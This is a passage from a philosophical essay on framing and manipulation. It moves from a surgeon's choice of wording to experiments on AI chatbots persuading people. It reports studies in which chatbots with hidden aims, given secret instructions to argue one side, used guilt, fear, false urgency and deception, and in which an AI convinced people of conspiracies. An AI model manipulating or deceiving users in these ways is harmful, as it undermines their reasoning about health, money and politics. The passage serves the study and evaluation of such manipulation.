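More generally, speakers tend to mention a quantity when it is higher than they or their listeners expected. "90% survive" therefore suggests a higher survival rate than expected, and "10% die" suggests a higher death rate. Even one small word can make this kind of difference. Someone who says that "a few" passengers died in a crash will probably go on to call it terrible, while someone who says that "few" died will probably call it lucky.

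A patient could reasonably learn something about her operation's risk from the surgeon's choice of words. As a made-up example, suppose she thinks it equally likely that her operation is safer or more dangerous than most. Suppose also that surgeons quote the survival rate 80% of the time when they consider an operation safer than most, and 40% of the time when they don't. She is then twice as likely to hear the survival rate if her operation is one of the safer ones, so hearing it should raise her confidence that it is from 50% to 67%.

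But if her own surgeon always quotes the survival rate, because that gets patients to consent, the wording gives her no information about the operation. Her estimate should stay at 50%, and it rises to 67% only because she doesn't know the surgeon's habit. She is in the same position as someone who hears about ten heads from a friend who never mentions tails.

So a frame picked for its effect can exploit a reasonable inference, depending on what the surgeon believes. If she thinks the operation is safer than most, the patient infers something true and would have little to complain about, even if the surgeon also hoped the patient would consent. If the surgeon thinks it is more dangerous than most, she is using a true figure to suggest something she believes is false, much as Pavel did when he said he was going to Pinsk. This would be deception on the usual definition. Because the inference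 is reasonable, patients can complain about the surgeon's wording without admitting to any mistake in their own reasoning.

This matters only if patients respond to what the wording suggests about the surgeon, not just to how it makes them feel. In framing experiments, researchers randomly assign the wording each participant reads, but participants don't know that. If participants are drawing conclusions from someone's choice of words, telling them the wording was assigned randomly should remove the effect, whereas the effect should remain if "die" is just more upsetting than "survive". Kühberger cites Sher and McKenzie's view that two descriptions give the same information only when nobody has deliberately chosen between them, as with random assignment.

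Some evidence suggests that inferences about speakers don't fully explain framing effects. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) got starlings used to receiving either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a reliable four pellets and a gamble on two or six. According to Kühberger, their choices showed much the same pattern as people's, although nobody had described anything to them. However, the starlings had learned to expect different amounts of food, which is not quite the same as hearing one amount described in different ways. Kühberger concludes that framing effects have several causes, including feelings, attention and sensible guesses about what speakers mean, and that they don't show people to be irrational.

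*On glasses half full or half empty* argues that we need to settle how people interpret the options before we can ask whether their choices are rational. The same applies to asking whether someone has manipulated them. Two surgeons might say the same sentence to a patient and get the same result, one by relying on her alarm at the word "die" and the other by relying on her trust in how doctors talk. On Noggle's account, both could be manipulating her, but they would be trying to induce different mistakes. The first would be trying to produce a feeling that doesn't fit the risk, and the second a false belief about it.

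### Giving both figures

An obvious remedy is to give both figures. In the disease problem, this also removes an ambiguity, because a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400.

In 2001, Druckman described the certain option as one in which 200 people will be saved and 400 will die, and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger points out that this could be because readers saw both numbers or because they saw both words, "saved" and "die". DeKay's full descriptions gave both numbers but used only one of the words. Some participants read that 200 people are saved and 400 are not saved, and others read that 200 do not die and 400 die. Among the 477 people who read full descriptions, the gap between the two versions was 10 points, less than half the usual size but too large to attribute to chance. Most earlier studies had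 found no gap, though many were small. DeKay's best explanation for the remaining gap is that "400 people are not saved" sounds milder than "nobody is saved".

A surgeon who wants to be fair should therefore probably say both that 90% of patients survive and that 10% die, though she still has to say one of them first. DeKay varied which half of a description came first, but the main results combine the two orders, so they don't show how much the order matters. A drawing of a hundred patients with ten shaded avoids the problem of order, but someone still has to decide whether to shade the dead or the survivors.

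After all this, the surgeon may still be able to predict that her presentation will slightly raise or lower the number of patients who consent. If the prediction claim is right, she would then be manipulating them even by giving the most balanced account she can.

### Predicting one person's response

These experiments predict what groups will do. The sender in the argument for the prediction claim knows what one particular person will do, which is much harder to predict. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how hard. In the study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States discussed an everyday question with an AI chatbot, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.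 For investing, the statement was that putting in more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial.

Shen and colleagues then had four AI models predict the second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of between 0.38 and 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the conversations clearly gave the models some useful information. But the best model, GPT-4o, was wrong by 14 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have been wrong by just under 16 points on average, because that is how much participants' ratings changed. The other three models were barely better than that or slightly worse.

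Giving the models information about each participant's background and personality made little difference. It raised the correlation for one model from 0.38 to 0.42 and barely changed the others. People's responses were also not generally easier to predict when the chatbot had a hidden aim. For three of the four models, the size of the errors did not differ significantly between the kinds of conversation. GPT-4o predicted best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the chatbot used personal information to pursue a harmful aim, perhaps because heavy-handed persuasion is easier to recognise.

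The models had an easier task than the sender in the argument, because they could read the whole conversation, including the participant's replies. The sender must know how someone would respond to each possible message before sending any of them. But newer AI models may predict better than these four, and so may a spouse of thirty years. The results also depend on the subject. People probably vary much more in how a chat about investing changes their opinions than in how they respond to a sign that says the museum is closed.

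If reliable prediction of individuals is rare, the prediction claim covers fewer senders than it first seems to. But people who worry about manipulation still have reason to worry. A hospital that prints leaflets for ten thousand patients may know quite accurately how many more will consent if it leaves out the death rate, without knowing which patients they will be. The leaflet is objectionable because of what it leaves out and why, and it would be no worse if the hospital knew which patients it would sway. This isn't a counterexample to the prediction claim, which doesn't say that only reliable predictors manipulate, but it suggests that the claim is mistaken about what the problem is.

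### Tailoring the message

Tailoring a message to someone might make it more persuasive even when the sender can't predict their response very well, but the evidence conflicts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast two findings in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages tailored to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, while Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation made an AI only slightly more persuasive in conversation. Shen and colleagues mention an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) in which aiming political messages at particular kinds of people brought mixed gains over general messages that were already persuasive.

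Akbulut and colleagues suggest that some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of personalisation. An AI might use someone's age and job, their answers to a personality test, or what they have just said. These differences also matter morally. A bank that tells anxious customers that their savings are in danger, and vain ones that clever people are switching accounts, is looking for whatever will move each of them, but the teacher's tailored lesson responds to the pupil's own reasons.

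In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested the kind of tailoring a teacher does. Participants explained a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and an AI replied with facts that addressed that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. The AI influenced people by answering their own evidence, and the effect lasted after they had had weeks to look for flaws in its answers, which is about as close to rational persuasion as an experiment is likely to get.

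However, lasting success doesn't prove that a method is honest. In January 2026, Costello and a larger group of colleagues published a paper whose title gives its main result, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Evidently, the same skill makes an AI good at answering someone's evidence and at supplying evidence for something false.

### Do facts do the persuading?

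Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes an AI persuasive in political conversations. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the results, the number of facts in an AI's answers mattered more than the model's size or how much it personalised its messages. Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that AI systems changed voters' minds in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

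Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made an AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate, so some of the apparent facts that listeners responded to were wrong. So even if people respond mainly to facts, AI persuasion may not be mostly legitimate by the standards of accounts that distinguish manipulation from giving reasons. Danry and colleagues (2025), whom Shen and colleagues cite, reported that deceptive explanations from AI systems changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

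A person who can produce twenty relevant facts has usually studied the subject, and a person with a bad case usually runs out of good material. A listener who can't check each claim may therefore sensibly treat the number of claims as a sign of the strength of the case. But the number is not good evidence when it comes from an AI that can list twenty points for either side in a few seconds, just as a surgeon's wording indicates nothing about the risk if she always quotes the survival rate.

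Accuracy alone would not fix the problem, because an AI told to argue one side can leave out thirty true facts on the other, as the used-car seller does on a smaller scale. Counting the facts in a message, or even just the true ones, doesn't show whether the sender selected them as the teacher would or as the seller would. To find out, researchers could have the AI argue the opposite case. If its list of facts were just as long, the length of the list would not be evidence for either side.

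### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues made one of the few attempts to measure manipulation separately from persuasion in general. They define rational persuasion as having transparent goals and offering facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that people can think over. They define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening people's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Their definition draws on Noggle, on Klenk, and on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, combining views that people in this debate usually treat as rivals.

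They also distinguish how an AI affects people's reasoning from what those people end up believing or doing. An attempt to manipulate someone harms their reasoning even if it fails, so they counted attempts as well as results.

The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and tested the AI model Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition, giving up part of a bonus to a campaign group, or staking money on an investment plan. The campaign groups, investment funds and food supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

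A third of the participants learned about the topic from cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the AI, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. It also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone in the other half. In the table of results, "strengthened" means that people moved further in the direction they already leaned, and "reversed" means that they changed sides.

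| | AI compared with cards | AI told to use tactics compared with AI not told to |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI changed opinions more and got more signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | AI changed opinions more and got people to stake more often | More opinions strengthened, otherwise no significant difference |
| Health | AI without the tactics strengthened fewer opinions than the cards | More opinions reversed |

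Another AI system checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30% of the AI's messages when the instructions called for them and in 9% when they didn't. The share of manipulative messages more than tripled, with no detectable gain in persuasion on policy.

Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it disparaged some group or encouraged distrust of the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to guilt because other approaches had already failed with a stubborn listener.

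Shen and colleagues similarly found little connection between tactics and results. They ran several existing tools for detecting manipulative or unethical persuasion on their 1,035 conversations, and the scores were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs had changed. The one exception was a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot seemed, which correlated only weakly with the change (0.14).

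This gap is to be expected if manipulation depends on the receiver's reasoning or the sender's purpose. A clumsy guilt trip is still an attempt at manipulation if it changes nothing, and a clear explanation may change a great deal without manipulating anyone. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of results "persuasive efficacy" because an opinion may have shifted for good reasons, bad ones or a mixture of both.

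But their design makes the distinction harder to draw than it needed to be. Even the AI told not to deceive hid its goal, so by their own definition it wasn't using rational persuasion. On Susser and his co-authors' view, it may have been manipulating people all along. The cards don't provide a neutral comparison either, since they too gave mostly one side of the case. The experiment needed a version in which the AI says openly which side it is arguing for and why, and then argues honestly. If that version had persuaded just as many people, we would know that the secrecy and the tactics added nothing.

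Counting tactics also requires taking a side on some disputed questions. Noggle, for instance, would object only to appeals to fear that are meant to cause more fear than the danger warrants. To identify these, the AI that checked the conversations would have to judge how worried people should be about a policy, and people who disagree about the policy will often disagree about that.

A different limitation of the opinion ratings is that they don't show whether the influence was legitimate. Suppose two people both move from 30 to 60 on whether to replace farm subsidies with direct payments. One has learned how much of the current subsidy goes missing and finds that important. The other felt guilty about disagreeing with such a friendly chatbot.

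A third rating, taken after participants had read the cards for the other side and had a few days to think, would be closer to the measurement Tarsney proposed. If the person who felt guilty returned to 30, that would be some evidence that the chatbot had led them away from their own considered view. But some people keep a view they were influenced into, out of pride or because they have already signed the petition. Participants could also learn little more about the funds and supplements, which are fictitious.
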